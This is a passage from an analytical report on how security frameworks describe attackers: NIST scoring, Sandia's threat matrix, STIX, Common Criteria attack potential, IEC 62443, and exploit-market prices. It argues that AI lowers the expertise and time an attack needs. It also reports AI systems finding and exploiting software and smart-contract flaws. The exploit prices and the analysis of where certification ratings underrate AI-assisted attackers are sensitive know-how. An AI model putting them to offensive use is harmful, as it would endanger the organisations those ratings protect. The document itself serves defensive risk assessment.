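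The threat description is also updated slowly. NRC staff review the threat every year, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*, but a review often changes nothing. GAO counted only two revisions of the power plant description between the late 1970s and 2006. One followed the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, and the other followed September 11. That pace may be tolerable for rifles and truck bombs, which change slowly, but it is much too slow for software. The NRC's 2026 changes also lengthened the interval between cybersecurity inspections from two years to three, as Nuclear News reported. Attackers will have access to several new generations of AI models between inspections.

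## Scoring capability, intent and targeting separately

The government defines the adversary for nuclear operators, but most other organisations have to describe their own attackers. They can use the method in NIST's guide to risk assessment, in which an analyst scores each attacker separately for capability, intent and targeting, meaning how deliberately the attacker chooses victims. The analyst can then raise one score without changing the others, for example when an attacker has gained skill from AI but still wants the same things from the same victims.

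### Five steps for each trait

NIST also lists types of adversary: individuals (outsiders and several kinds of insider), groups, organisations such as competitors and suppliers, and nation-states. But analysts score every type on the same three scales, and NIST sets no fixed score or upper limit for any type. An analyst could give an individual the top capability score and a nation-state the bottom one.

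| Step | Score out of 10 (out of 100) | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0 (0–4) | Very limited expertise, resources and opportunities for a successful attack | Disrupt, take over or deface systems, without caring about detection | May have no particular target |
| Low | 2 (5–20) | Limited expertise, resources and opportunities for a successful attack | Obtain sensitive information, or disrupt or take over systems, without caring about detection | Uses public information to pick a class of valuable organisations, then looks for easy opportunities |
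| Moderate | 5 (21–79) | Moderate means, with opportunities for several successful attacks | Obtain or change specific information, or disrupt systems, from a foothold inside them, while trying to avoid detection | Uses public information to pursue particular organisations persistently |
| High | 8 (80–95) | Sophisticated expertise and significant resources, with opportunities for several coordinated attacks | Undermine critical parts of the organisation's main work, now or later, while taking great care to stay hidden | Uses its own reconnaissance to pursue one organisation, including key staff |
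| Very high | 10 (96–100) | Very sophisticated expertise and ample resources, and can create opportunities for continuous, coordinated attacks | Cripple or destroy the organisation's main work, hiding only as far as success requires | Also learns from its earlier attacks, and may pursue suppliers and partners |

The bottom two steps for capability differ only in whether the attacker's means are "limited" or "very limited". The higher steps are easier to tell apart because an analyst can look for several attacks, or for coordination between them. Every step combines expertise, resources and opportunity into one score, so it is unclear how far the score should rise if AI gives an attacker expertise but no extra money or access.

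The intent scale also combines the harm an attacker wants to do with how much the attacker cares about being noticed. The two do not rise together, because concern about detection increases up to the High step and then falls at the top, where the attacker hides only as much as the plan requires. The thieves who want the medical scanner designs fit the Moderate step well, since they want particular files and would prefer not to be noticed.

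The numbers look more precise than they are. On the 100-point version, Moderate runs from 21 to 79, so an attacker could improve a great deal without leaving that level. A capability score of 5 is higher than a score of 2, but it doesn't mean the attacker is two and a half times as capable. *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012), a Sandia National Laboratories report, cites security specialist Andrew Jaquith's warning that numbers assigned to subjective ratings are still just ratings.

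### From scores to likelihood

The analyst next uses the scores to judge the likelihood of a particular attack. The analyst first estimates how likely the attacker is to start it, given the attacker's capability, intent and targeting. The analyst then estimates how likely the attack is to do harm once it has started, which depends on the attacker's capability and how serious the target's weaknesses are, and finally combines the two likelihoods. NIST explains that these likelihoods are scores based on evidence and judgement, not statistical probabilities.

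Capability therefore counts twice. An attacker who becomes more skilled is more likely to try an attack and more likely to succeed.

NIST assumes that attackers will not start an attack they know is beyond them. Someone who relies on an AI system may misjudge what it can do, and may lose little by trying. A failed attempt can still crash a system or expose data. NIST also lets an organisation drop an attack from its assessment if it has not identified any adversary able to carry it out. This saves work, but the dropped attacks include those that AI could enable adversaries to carry out. NIST does tell organisations to keep monitoring attackers' capabilities and update their assessments, but lets them decide how often.

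Organisations can also choose to combine the two likelihoods by taking the higher one (the maximum rule), the lower one (the minimum rule) or a weighted average, or they can ignore one of them. An organisation that ignores the likelihood of an attack starting assumes that if an attack could do harm, somebody will try it. Intent and targeting then have little effect on the result, and the organisation is close to defining its attackers by capability alone.

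### The same AI under different rules

Suppose a gang steals whatever sensitive data it can find at medical device companies and does not care who notices. Its capability, intent and targeting are all Low (2). It then starts using an AI system that raises its capability to Moderate (5). One company has weaknesses that score High (8) for severity.

NIST gives no formula for turning these scores into the two likelihoods. A simple choice is to use the lowest relevant score for each, assuming that a shortage of any one factor limits an attack. The likelihood that the gang starts an attack on this company then stays at 2 when it gets the AI, because its intent and targeting have not changed. The likelihood that an attack does harm is the lower of capability and severity, so it rises from 2 to 5. The overall score rises from 2 to 5 under the maximum rule but stays at 2 under the minimum rule.

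If the scanner thieves also began with a capability of 2 but had Moderate intent and targeting, both likelihoods would instead rise from 2 to 5.

| Rule for combining the likelihoods | The gang, before and after AI | The scanner thieves, before and after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2, then 5 | 2, then 5 |
| Minimum | 2, then 2 | 2, then 5 |
| Average with equal weights | 2, then 3.5 | 2, then 5 |
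| NIST's sample table | Low, then Low | Low, then Moderate |

The thieves were already interested enough in the company and lacked only skill, so AI makes them a greater threat under every rule. Whether the company notices the change in the gang depends on the rule. The minimum rule is reasonable if the gang attacks only a few companies and is unlikely to choose this one. It is much less safe if AI also lets the gang attack every company in the sector. The analyst should then raise the likelihood of an attack starting, even though the gang is no more interested in this company than before.

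NIST leaves almost all the important inputs to judgement: the scores, the boundaries between steps, the time period, the combining rule and any weights. An organisation with little evidence may assume the worst, or may assume that an attack nobody has seen is unlikely. The second assumption would keep the score for a new kind of AI-assisted attack low until somebody had suffered one. NIST warns that experts can reach quite different results from the same scale unless each step has clear definitions or good examples, and it tells organisations to write down the rules they use. This flexibility helps because the guide has to cover both office networks and weapons systems, but a score of 5 in one organisation may not match a 5 in another. Product certifiers try to be more consistent by giving points for the effort an attack requires.

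### Sandia's matrix without names

Sandia designed its threat matrix to describe attackers without naming them. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) explains that most detailed information about the strongest attackers was classified, so power companies could not use it to plan their defences. With the matrix, an intelligence analyst could tell a company to prepare for a Level 3 threat without revealing who it was. Leaving out the name also removed the assumptions that people attached to it, often from news coverage. According to *Red Team Metrics* (2008), Sandia's own red teams also replaced categories such as "nation-state" and "cyber terrorist" with threat levels in their newer models.

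The matrix has eight levels, and Level 1 is the most dangerous. Three of its seven columns describe commitment: how determined attackers are, how well they keep secrets, and how long they can prepare. The other four describe resources: technical staff, knowledge of computers, knowledge of physical systems, and the ability to get someone inside a restricted system. A Level 1 attacker has hundreds of technical staff, can prepare for years or decades, and scores high on everything else. A Level 8 attacker is one person or a few people who can prepare for days or weeks and score low on everything else.

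This is more detailed than NIST's single capability score, but it still ties skill to the attacker's organisation. Duggan and colleagues count only the knowledge of the group's own members, not knowledge "found or purchased outside". They treat money and technology as "multipliers", which can make an attacker stronger without changing its level. They also assume a group of a few people cannot have a high level of knowledge, because it cannot run a research programme or share much information.

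Someone working alone, with little commitment and no inside access, could break all of these assumptions by using AI to do expert computer work. Purchased expertise does not count, so this person matches Level 8 in every column. Even if an analyst counted the AI's expertise, six of the seven columns would still match Level 8. Duggan and colleagues tell analysts to choose the most similar profile when none fits exactly, so the person would stay at the bottom level. Their examples of low-level threats are vandals who shot at transmission towers, stole cable and felled trees onto power lines. A company prepared for such vandals would not be ready for someone who can do expert computer work with AI.

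Duggan and colleagues describe the attributes as independent, but they also say that attackers with more technical staff necessarily have more determination, knowledge and access. The matrix does not always follow that rule, since Level 7 attackers have tens of technical staff and little knowledge, while Level 6 attackers have only a few people and moderate knowledge. Duggan and colleagues recommend updating the matrix regularly and adding columns where necessary. A column for expertise from outside the group would now be an obvious addition.

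Duggan and colleagues tried the matrix on past attacks, including the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. They placed the attacker in one of the top three levels, assuming that a single organisation was responsible. But many of the attacks came from ordinary computers, partly because someone had posted instructions online. Duggan and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to redo the analysis if the attackers had acted separately. Analysts can mistake a crowd of unskilled people with good instructions for a large professional organisation, and they face a similar problem when AI does the skilled work.

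### Separate fields in STIX

STIX does not have to produce a single level or score, so it can record more of an adversary's attributes separately. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) has a set of terms for motivation alongside its fields for actor type, resources and sophistication. An analyst can therefore describe a skilled but poorly funded group that wants only money without deciding whether it is a Level 4 or a Level 6.

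STIX also has separate records for tools, malicious software and infrastructure, which analysts can link to an actor's record. They could record an unskilled group and the AI system it uses as two linked entries. If the AI company then closed the group's account, analysts could update the link without reassessing the group's own skill. NIST's capability score and Sandia's knowledge column don't separate a group's own skill from the capability of the AI system it uses. However, a STIX record contains no estimate of how likely an attack is, so the recipient has to make one.

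### Why the name still matters

Capability scores leave out an attacker's identity, intent and targets. Identity is often the best available evidence of what an attacker wants. NIST says that knowing who is behind an attack helps an organisation understand what the attacker hopes to gain, and that knowing the attacker's intent and targets narrows the attacks worth considering.

A company cannot tell from a capability score alone which attackers will keep trying. Two groups might have identical scores, though one works for a foreign intelligence service and the other steals data to sell. If the company improves its defences, the thieves may well move on to an easier victim. The intelligence officers may have orders to get into this company in particular, and if so they will come back with another method. Deterrence also affects the groups differently. The thieves may fear arrest if they travel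 abroad, whereas the officers have a government to protect them, and that government may worry about retaliation.

Intent is also hard to score without some idea of who the attacker is. Duggan and colleagues rated the determination of Estonia's attackers as high partly because the government's decision to move a Soviet war memorial had set off the attacks. They didn't name the attacker, but they still relied on a guess about what sort of people would care about the memorial. OASIS described the actor record in an older version of STIX as covering "presumed intent", and "presumed" is fair because analysts can seldom observe intent directly.

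These are good reasons to record identity, but they do not justify using it to set the capability score. An analyst can use identity as evidence for the intent and targeting scores and judge capability from other evidence. *A Threat Analysis Framework as Applied to Critical Infrastructures* (Duggan and Michalski, 2007) separates identifying the adversary, building generic threat profiles and discovering the adversary's intent. After the gang that steals from medical device companies starts using AI, the label "criminal group" may be a good reason to leave its intent score at 2, but not its capability score.

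A group's identity is some evidence of its capability. The Defense Science Board warned that strong attackers keep their best techniques in reserve, so government backing is good evidence that a group can do more than it has shown. A lack of backing is weaker evidence that a group cannot do more, especially if it can buy skill. A label can therefore justify raising a capability score, but it should not set an upper limit.

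Analysts should also reconsider intent and targeting whenever capability rises. NIST expects attackers not to pursue goals they don't think they can achieve. A gang that has never tried to steal scanner designs may have assumed that it couldn't get them.

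## Attack potential: scoring the effort an attack requires

Laboratories that certify security products score attacks before they describe attackers. They look for ways to break the product and give each one points for the time, skill and other inputs it needs. The total is the attack potential that the attack requires, and the attacker is anyone who can supply it, whether a criminal, a spy or a student.

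Many laboratories follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and office printers. The points below come from its manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022). ISO/IEC (2026) has since revised the matching international standard, mainly its terminology and the evaluators' tasks, but Combitech's *Current certifications* still lists CEM:2022 for products with 2026 certification numbers.

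### Points and bands

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find the flaw, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; each further month adds 3 up to four months (13), then 2 up to six months (17); anything longer 19 |
| Expertise in this type of product and in attack methods | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of this product's design | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
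| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The points for knowledge depend on how closely the developer guards the information. The developer may share restricted information with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals know critical information. The window of opportunity covers how long an attacker needs access to the product and how many copies the attack requires. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and "difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred copies. If an attack takes two weeks and the key it targets changes every week, the evaluator treats the attack as infeasible, whatever its other scores.

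The attack potential score excludes the attacker's motivation, which developers consider earlier, when they decide how strong an attacker the product should withstand. They then aim for one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The product fails if even one successful attack scores too low for that level.

| Total points | Attack potential required | Highest level the product can still meet |
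|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

One example in the manual is a terminal that users unlock with a four- to six-digit number. The rules forbid repeated digits and simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit numbers. The terminal locks after six failed attempts, but an attacker who pauses to avoid the lock can make about one attempt a minute. On average the attacker needs 2,513 attempts, or about 42 hours. A layman with ordinary equipment could do this within a week, and the manual gives the attack 1 point. Under the manual's own table, the score appears to be 2, with one point for time and one for access, but the terminal fails at either score.

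Common Criteria acknowledges that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Two attacks with the same total can also suit very different people. One attack that scores 21 might take an expert three months, using public information, some specialised equipment and brief access. Another that scores 21 might take a proficient person a day, using sensitive design documents, bespoke equipment and moderate access. A patient outsider could attempt the first, but the second would suit an employee with access to the developer's laboratory.

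### One attack, scored twice

Suppose the medical scanner company wants to buy a gateway, the device its staff use to connect to the office network from home. An evaluator finds a way to break in. An expert would need up to three months to discover the flaw and build a working exploit. The expert would use public documentation, a few purchased gateways and extensive attack programs, and the programs count as specialised equipment. The attack scores 21, so the gateway meets AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5.

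The second calculation uses assumed figures for illustration. In it, AI tools shorten the work to a month and supply enough expertise for a merely proficient person to do it.

| Factor | Expert without AI | Proficient person with AI (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 10 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
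| Total | 21 (High) | 12 (Enhanced-Basic) |

The gateway drops two bands and now meets only AVA_VAN.2. The shorter time alone would have reduced the score to 15, and the lower expertise alone would have reduced it to 18, both in the Moderate band. If the AI also wrote the attack programs so easily that the evaluator counted them as standard equipment, the total would be 8 and the gateway would fail every level.

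The evaluator also has to decide how to score the AI itself. The manual defines standard equipment as readily available, so an AI system that anyone can subscribe to would probably score 0 and leave the total at 12. A system that its developer shares with only a few organisations would fit the description of bespoke equipment because its distribution is controlled, and the total would be 15. The gateway's rating would then fall from Moderate to Enhanced-Basic when the developer opened the system to the public.

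This treatment of AI follows the logic of the manual, which notes that expertise, equipment and time can partly replace one another, and that free tools made by other people can let attackers with little expertise use equipment effectively. But the points for time and expertise reflect how scarce skilled human labour is, so an unchanged product can lose its rating when AI makes that labour less scarce.

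Other parts of the score are more stable. An attack that needs sensitive design information, difficult access and bespoke equipment scores 24 before the evaluator adds anything for time or expertise, so it would require High potential even if a layman could finish it in a day. Some products also limit how fast an attacker can work. If the terminal required six digits, an attacker at one terminal would need about 52 days on average, which is worth 7 points for time. AI could not make the terminal accept guesses any faster, although it might help the attacker guess carelessly chosen numbers.

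### Attacks nobody tested

A certificate is most likely to become misleading because of attacks that the evaluator set aside. Evaluators working at AVA_VAN.4 do not have to test for flaws that take more than Moderate attack potential to exploit. If they find one anyway, they record it as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that is too hard for the assumed attacker to use. The gateway's flaw, at 21 points, would be a residual vulnerability.

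Evaluators record the points for each factor, so certification bodies could use these lists to find products at risk from AI. They could rescore the time and expertise without repeating the whole evaluation. But rescoring would not reveal flaws that evaluators never looked for because finding them seemed like too much work.

Existing checks mainly look for newly published flaws. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, in *Scheme Note 22* (2022), calls for another search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass before it finalizes its review of the evaluation report. That search could miss the gateway's flaw, which is unpublished and has only become easier to exploit.

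Laboratories also have limited time. A working group described in GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) rates attacks on software, and its topics include how to deal with large amounts of complex code in limited time. AI could help laboratories with this too. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has built and tested its own AI system for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A laboratory without such tools may overestimate how long an attack would take someone who has them.

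### Separate scores for smart cards

Smart card evaluators use a version of the method that scores the first attack separately from later ones. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives one set of points for identifying an attack and another for exploiting it on a second card. Evaluators assume that the first attacker writes instructions and a different attacker follows them. They add the two scores, and a card needs at least 31 points to count as resistant to High attackers.

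The split helps show where AI would matter. ENISA defines experts partly by their ability to invent attacks or adapt complex ones to a new target, whereas proficient attackers follow existing procedures and adjust the settings. An AI system that could adapt a published attack to a new card would therefore supply much of the skill that proficient attackers lack. Replacing an expert with a proficient person takes 3 points off identification and 2 off exploitation, so an attack that scored 33 would score 28 and the card would fall from High to Moderate.

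Some card attacks also need expensive machines. ENISA classifies equipment mainly by purchase price: standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000, and bespoke above that. It counts online services as equipment, so an ordinary AI subscription would probably be standard. The subscription would not give the attacker a focused ion beam, which can cut and add wires inside a chip, or the practice needed to use one.

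Smart card certifiers already expect scores to fall. Once a new type of attack has been around long enough, the certification body sets a date after which evaluators stop giving points for inventing it. ENISA also expects to revise the tables as computers become faster and tools become cheaper. The same procedure could account for AI, but certifiers would have to revise the points for expertise across many attacks at once, and probably more often.

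The standards projects under way in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern products that contain AI. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the notice for an October conference talk, describes a project to apply attack potential to deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG 3 Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026) names a project to evaluate AI functions under the Common Criteria. These projects should help evaluators score attacks on AI products, but they do not determine how many points an attacker's time and expertise should earn when the attacker uses AI.

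### Attackers described in words

IEC 62443, a family of standards for the control systems that run factories and power networks, describes attackers without scoring them in points. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* sets out the IEC 62443 scale, which starts at SL 0, where no protection is required. These SLs are separate from RAND's security levels for AI developers.

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
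|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

An assessor uses these words mainly at the start. According to the IEC, which publishes the standards, the owner's system is divided into zones, and each zone gets a target level based on its threats and risks. The standards list technical requirements for each level. The assessor can then check whether the system has the required controls without estimating how long an attack would take.

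This is easier than scoring attacks, but it depends heavily on the first judgement. No number separates "low" resources from "moderate" ones. Suppliers sometimes make up for this by returning to actor categories. For example, the guide for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, has a "Who?" entry for each level, and the entry for SL 2 lists individuals and companies with generic security knowledge.

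AI also makes the four columns harder to use together. A person with little money and only mild interest in a factory might use AI to obtain sophisticated means and some knowledge of industrial control. That person belongs at SL 2 for resources and motivation but at SL 3 for means and skills. The assessor should choose SL 3, because the controls have to stop what the attacker can do, and low motivation offers little protection if an attempt takes almost no money or effort. ISASecure, a certification programme for control systems, notes that attackers' means, resources, skills and motivation have increased significantly. A target level chosen years ago may therefore be too low, even if the wording of the standard still seems to fit.

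Article 52 of the European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) sets three assurance levels for certified products: basic, substantial and high. Evaluation at the substantial level should reduce the risk of attacks by "actors with limited skills and resources", and evaluation at the high level should reduce the risk of state-of-the-art attacks by actors with "significant" skills and resources. The Act sets minimum checks, from a review of technical documents at the basic level to penetration testing at the high level, but it does not define "limited" or "significant".

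The scheme that applies the Act through the Common Criteria gives evaluators a usable definition. QIMA's *Mapping EUCC to Common Criteria* explains that the level of vulnerability analysis determines which assurance level a product attains. The European Union's rules for the scheme match "substantial" to AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and "high" to AVA_VAN.3 through AVA_VAN.5. On the general points table, a product can therefore qualify as "substantial" if every successful attack on it scores at least 10, and as "high" if every one scores at least 14.

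By that measure, the scanner company's gateway rates "high" when its easiest attack scores 21, but only "substantial" when AI reduces the score to 12. A buyer who saw only "high" on an old certificate could not tell that the rating had depended on the attack requiring three months of an expert's time.

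## Exploit prices and attack cost as measures of an attacker's resources

A buyer can use attack potential scores to compare two products, but not to tell whether breaking into either would be profitable for a thief. For that, the buyer needs to compare the cost of an attack, in money, with the value of what the product protects. Money is also a natural unit for an attacker's resources, because an attacker can use it to hire people, rent servers and buy exploits. It works less well for attackers who already have all of these.

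### The cheapest way in

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. He took the idea from cryptographers, who estimate what an adversary would have to spend to break a cipher with the cheapest tools and the best known methods.

The same calculation works for routes that need no software flaw, such as bribery. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds will spend c ÷ p on average. The cost to break is the smallest c ÷ p among all the routes into the system. The invented figures below are for the medical scanner company whose designs the thieves want.

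| Route | Cost of one attempt | Chance of success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing an employee | $2,000 | 10% | $20,000 |
| Bribing an employee | $30,000 | 50% | $60,000 |
| Buying an exploit for the gateway and hiring someone to use it | $120,000 | 80% | $150,000 |

The company's cost to break is $20,000, and a better gateway would not raise it. If the company made phishing useless, the cost would rise to $60,000 and stay there until the company also dealt with bribery.

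An expected cost is an average. Thieves with $20,000 could afford ten phishing attempts, for about a 65 percent chance of getting in. For a 95 percent chance, they would need 29 attempts and $58,000. A requirement to withstand an attacker with a given budget is therefore incomplete unless it also states what chance of success is acceptable.

Schechter wanted companies to measure a product's cost to break by offering rewards. If a company pays $5,000 for a working exploit against a competitor's product, that product's cost to break is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same price. For its own product, the company would pay for every new flaw and fix each one until the reports stopped. It could then say that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward.

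The second measurement is weaker because reports may stop when nobody is looking for flaws, or when the people who find them have a better offer elsewhere. In *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025), Schneier quotes Apple's announcement that it was doubling its top reward to $2 million for attacks comparable to those of commercial spyware. Brokers were already offering several times that amount.

### Who buys exploits, and for how much

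Governments are the main customers for the most expensive exploits. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) reports that many states buy offensive tools on the open market. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes the American part of that market, based on interviews with about thirty people in and around it. Large defence contractors sell to government agencies and pass some of the work to small research firms or individuals. Some firms sell a year's subscription to everything they find. A researcher with no government contacts usually has to sell through a broker.

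Zerodium, an American exploit broker, published the first full price list in 2015. The table shows the highest prices brokers offered for a complete attack on a phone. Most of the figures come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of public records and reporting. Such an attack usually needs an exploit chain, which is several exploits that work in sequence. The highest offers are for "zero-click" chains, which need no action from the victim.

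| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense, Dubai | $3 million | $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero, Russia | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |
| 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |

Crowdfense's 2024 programme offered up to $9 million for an exploit chain delivered by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. In March 2025 Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for an attack on the messaging service Telegram.

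Prices rose partly because phones became harder to break into. SecurityWeek explains that a single flaw is seldom enough to compromise a modern phone, so brokers ask for exploit chains. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that one exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time research. Competition also contributed to the rise. The news site ForkLog attributes Zerodium's decline to richer rivals such as Crowdfense and to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the time an exploit stayed useful.

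The price also depends on whom the buyers want to spy on. In its appendix on broker prices, TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* (2026) lists Crowdfense's offer for an exploit against a Cisco or Fortinet network device as $100,000, a small fraction of the iPhone price. These devices sit between a company's network and the internet, and attackers have used a single such exploit against hundreds of victims. TrendAI, a security company that runs its own programme for buying flaws and reporting them to vendors, considers these exploits badly underpriced for the access they give. The scanner company's gateway is one of these devices, so the company should not take comfort from the millions that brokers offer for phone exploits.

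### What a price leaves out

Nearly all the published prices are offers. Completed sales rarely become public, but the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) describes one that did through a criminal case. Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. A prosecutor put the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and the court ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million. His employer lost $35 million.

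*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* treats the $1.3 million as the amount Williams received, or about $160,000 per component, and contrasts it with Operation Zero's $20 million offer. This comparison overstates the gap, because Williams sold components and the offer was for a complete attack on a phone. But an analyst could still defend valuing the eight components at anywhere from $1.3 million to $35 million.

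A gang with $4 million in cash could not have bought them legally, because Williams's employer sold only to the US government and selected allies. The gang would have needed a thief or a less selective broker. Crowdfense sells to institutional customers, and Operation Zero sells to Russian ones. Two attackers with the same budget can therefore have quite different capabilities, depending on who will sell to them.

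Exclusivity also raises the price. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum asked for about $30,000 for an exploit against Fortinet equipment, or $60,000 to sell it to only one buyer. A thief who planned to use the exploit quickly might accept the cheaper offer, but a spy would worry that another buyer would use it carelessly and alert the vendor.

There are so few buyers and sellers that the price of a flaw can depend on who is negotiating. When the researcher Charlie Miller was selling a Linux flaw in the 2000s, one US agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Brokers also add margins. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a poorly informed researcher might sell a flaw for $100,000 and the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. Criminal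 markets are even harder to assess because some advertised exploits are fake or incomplete and many deals are private, as a Kaspersky analyst explains in EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*.

An exploit is only part of an attack. The attacker also needs malicious software to run once the exploit works, servers to control it, and people who know what to look for. Williams's contracts included further payments for support after the sale, presumably because exploits stop working when their targets change. Some customers pay for the whole service instead. A leaked 2016 price list from NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, listed a $500,000 installation fee and $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones targeted.

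Other attackers buy the results of someone else's hack. According to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a US indictment of employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, documented prices of $10,000 to $75,000 per hacked email account. Criminals also sell access to companies they have broken into. Rapid7, a security company, found 530 such offers on five forums over six months. For a company whose access is for sale, the cost to break is the seller's asking price, and the price of zero-days hardly matters.

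### Building once and attacking many times

Analysts commonly judge an attack's feasibility by estimating its cost. RAND warns that this can understate the threat from highly capable attackers, especially states with significant infrastructure. In its example, an analyst estimates that a remote code execution exploit for Chrome costs $500,000 to buy or develop. That may be a fair estimate of the end-to-end cost, including development. But a state with an established programme routinely develops such capabilities, maintains them and uses them many times, so its marginal cost for each attack is much lower.

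Suppose an intelligence service spends $10 million on exploits, malware, servers and training, then another $50,000 per operation on staff time and expenses.

| Operations so far | Average cost of each | Cost of the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,050,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 | $1,050,000 | $50,000 |
| 100 | $150,000 | $50,000 |

A company might decide to withstand attackers who can spend up to $1 million on an operation. That limit includes an attacker who already has a $10 million arsenal and needs only $50,000 for the next operation, though the company would probably assume otherwise. This attacker can use the whole arsenal against the company, and is much stronger than one who starts from nothing with $1 million. RAND's operational capacity levels distinguish between the two because they include prior infrastructure and access as well as a budget.

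The longer exploits last, the further an attacker can spread the fixed cost. The best historical evidence is RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), in which Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, but a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half. Once someone had found a usable flaw, developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days. DeSombre Bernsen's more recent estimate of six to eighteen months also includes the search for the flaw.

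Reusing an exploit still has a cost, however, because each operation might expose it. If a chain would cost $5 million to replace and each use carries a 2 percent chance of losing it, every operation has an expected cost of $100,000. That helps explain the Defense Science Board's warning that strong attackers hold back their best techniques. Mature intelligence agencies still rely mainly on known exploits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*. The $1 million ceiling is still unjustified, because the service can use its expensive tools if the scanner designs matter enough to it.

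Criminals can spread their costs too. Schechter suggested in 2002 that a system costing $1,000 to break was strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, but added in a footnote that this failed if the thief could use the same attack ten or more times. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) focused on such thieves and asked how to protect a product that many organisations use from someone who exploits one flaw against all of them. A gang that pays $100,000 for a gateway exploit and uses it on 200 companies has spent $500 on each. A small company that thinks its data is worth too little to justify a zero-day is wrongly comparing the data's value with the exploit's full price instead of the cost per victim.

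### What AI does to the cost of finding flaws

AI developers and evaluators now publish the cost of using their systems to find flaws. The figures vary enormously, partly because some exclude failed attempts.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The competing systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws the organisers had planted, and tried to repair them. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 real ones the organisers had not known about. The average cost was about $152 per task, meaning for each piece of software examined, not for each flaw found.

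*AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (Xiao, Killian and colleagues, 2025) includes failed attempts in the cost of a successful attack. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 examine 2,849 smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, none of which had a known flaw. Each attempt cost about $1.22, and the whole search cost $3,476. GPT-5 found two contracts it could steal from and wrote exploits for both that worked in a simulation. The cost per success was therefore $1,738, more than a thousand times the cost of a single attempt. Together, the exploits would have earned $3,694, an average profit of about $109 each.

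Leaving out failed runs can make finding flaws with AI seem almost free. By Anthropic's account, its Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in one of about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 altogether. The successful run cost roughly $50, but nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. The blog Live in the Future reported the $50 as the cost of finding the flaw and called it a 50,000-fold reduction from Zerodium's $2.5 million offer for an Android exploit chain. The thousand runs also produced several dozen lesser findings, so each finding cost a few hundred dollars on average, but an attacker who needed that particular flaw should expect to pay closer to $20,000.

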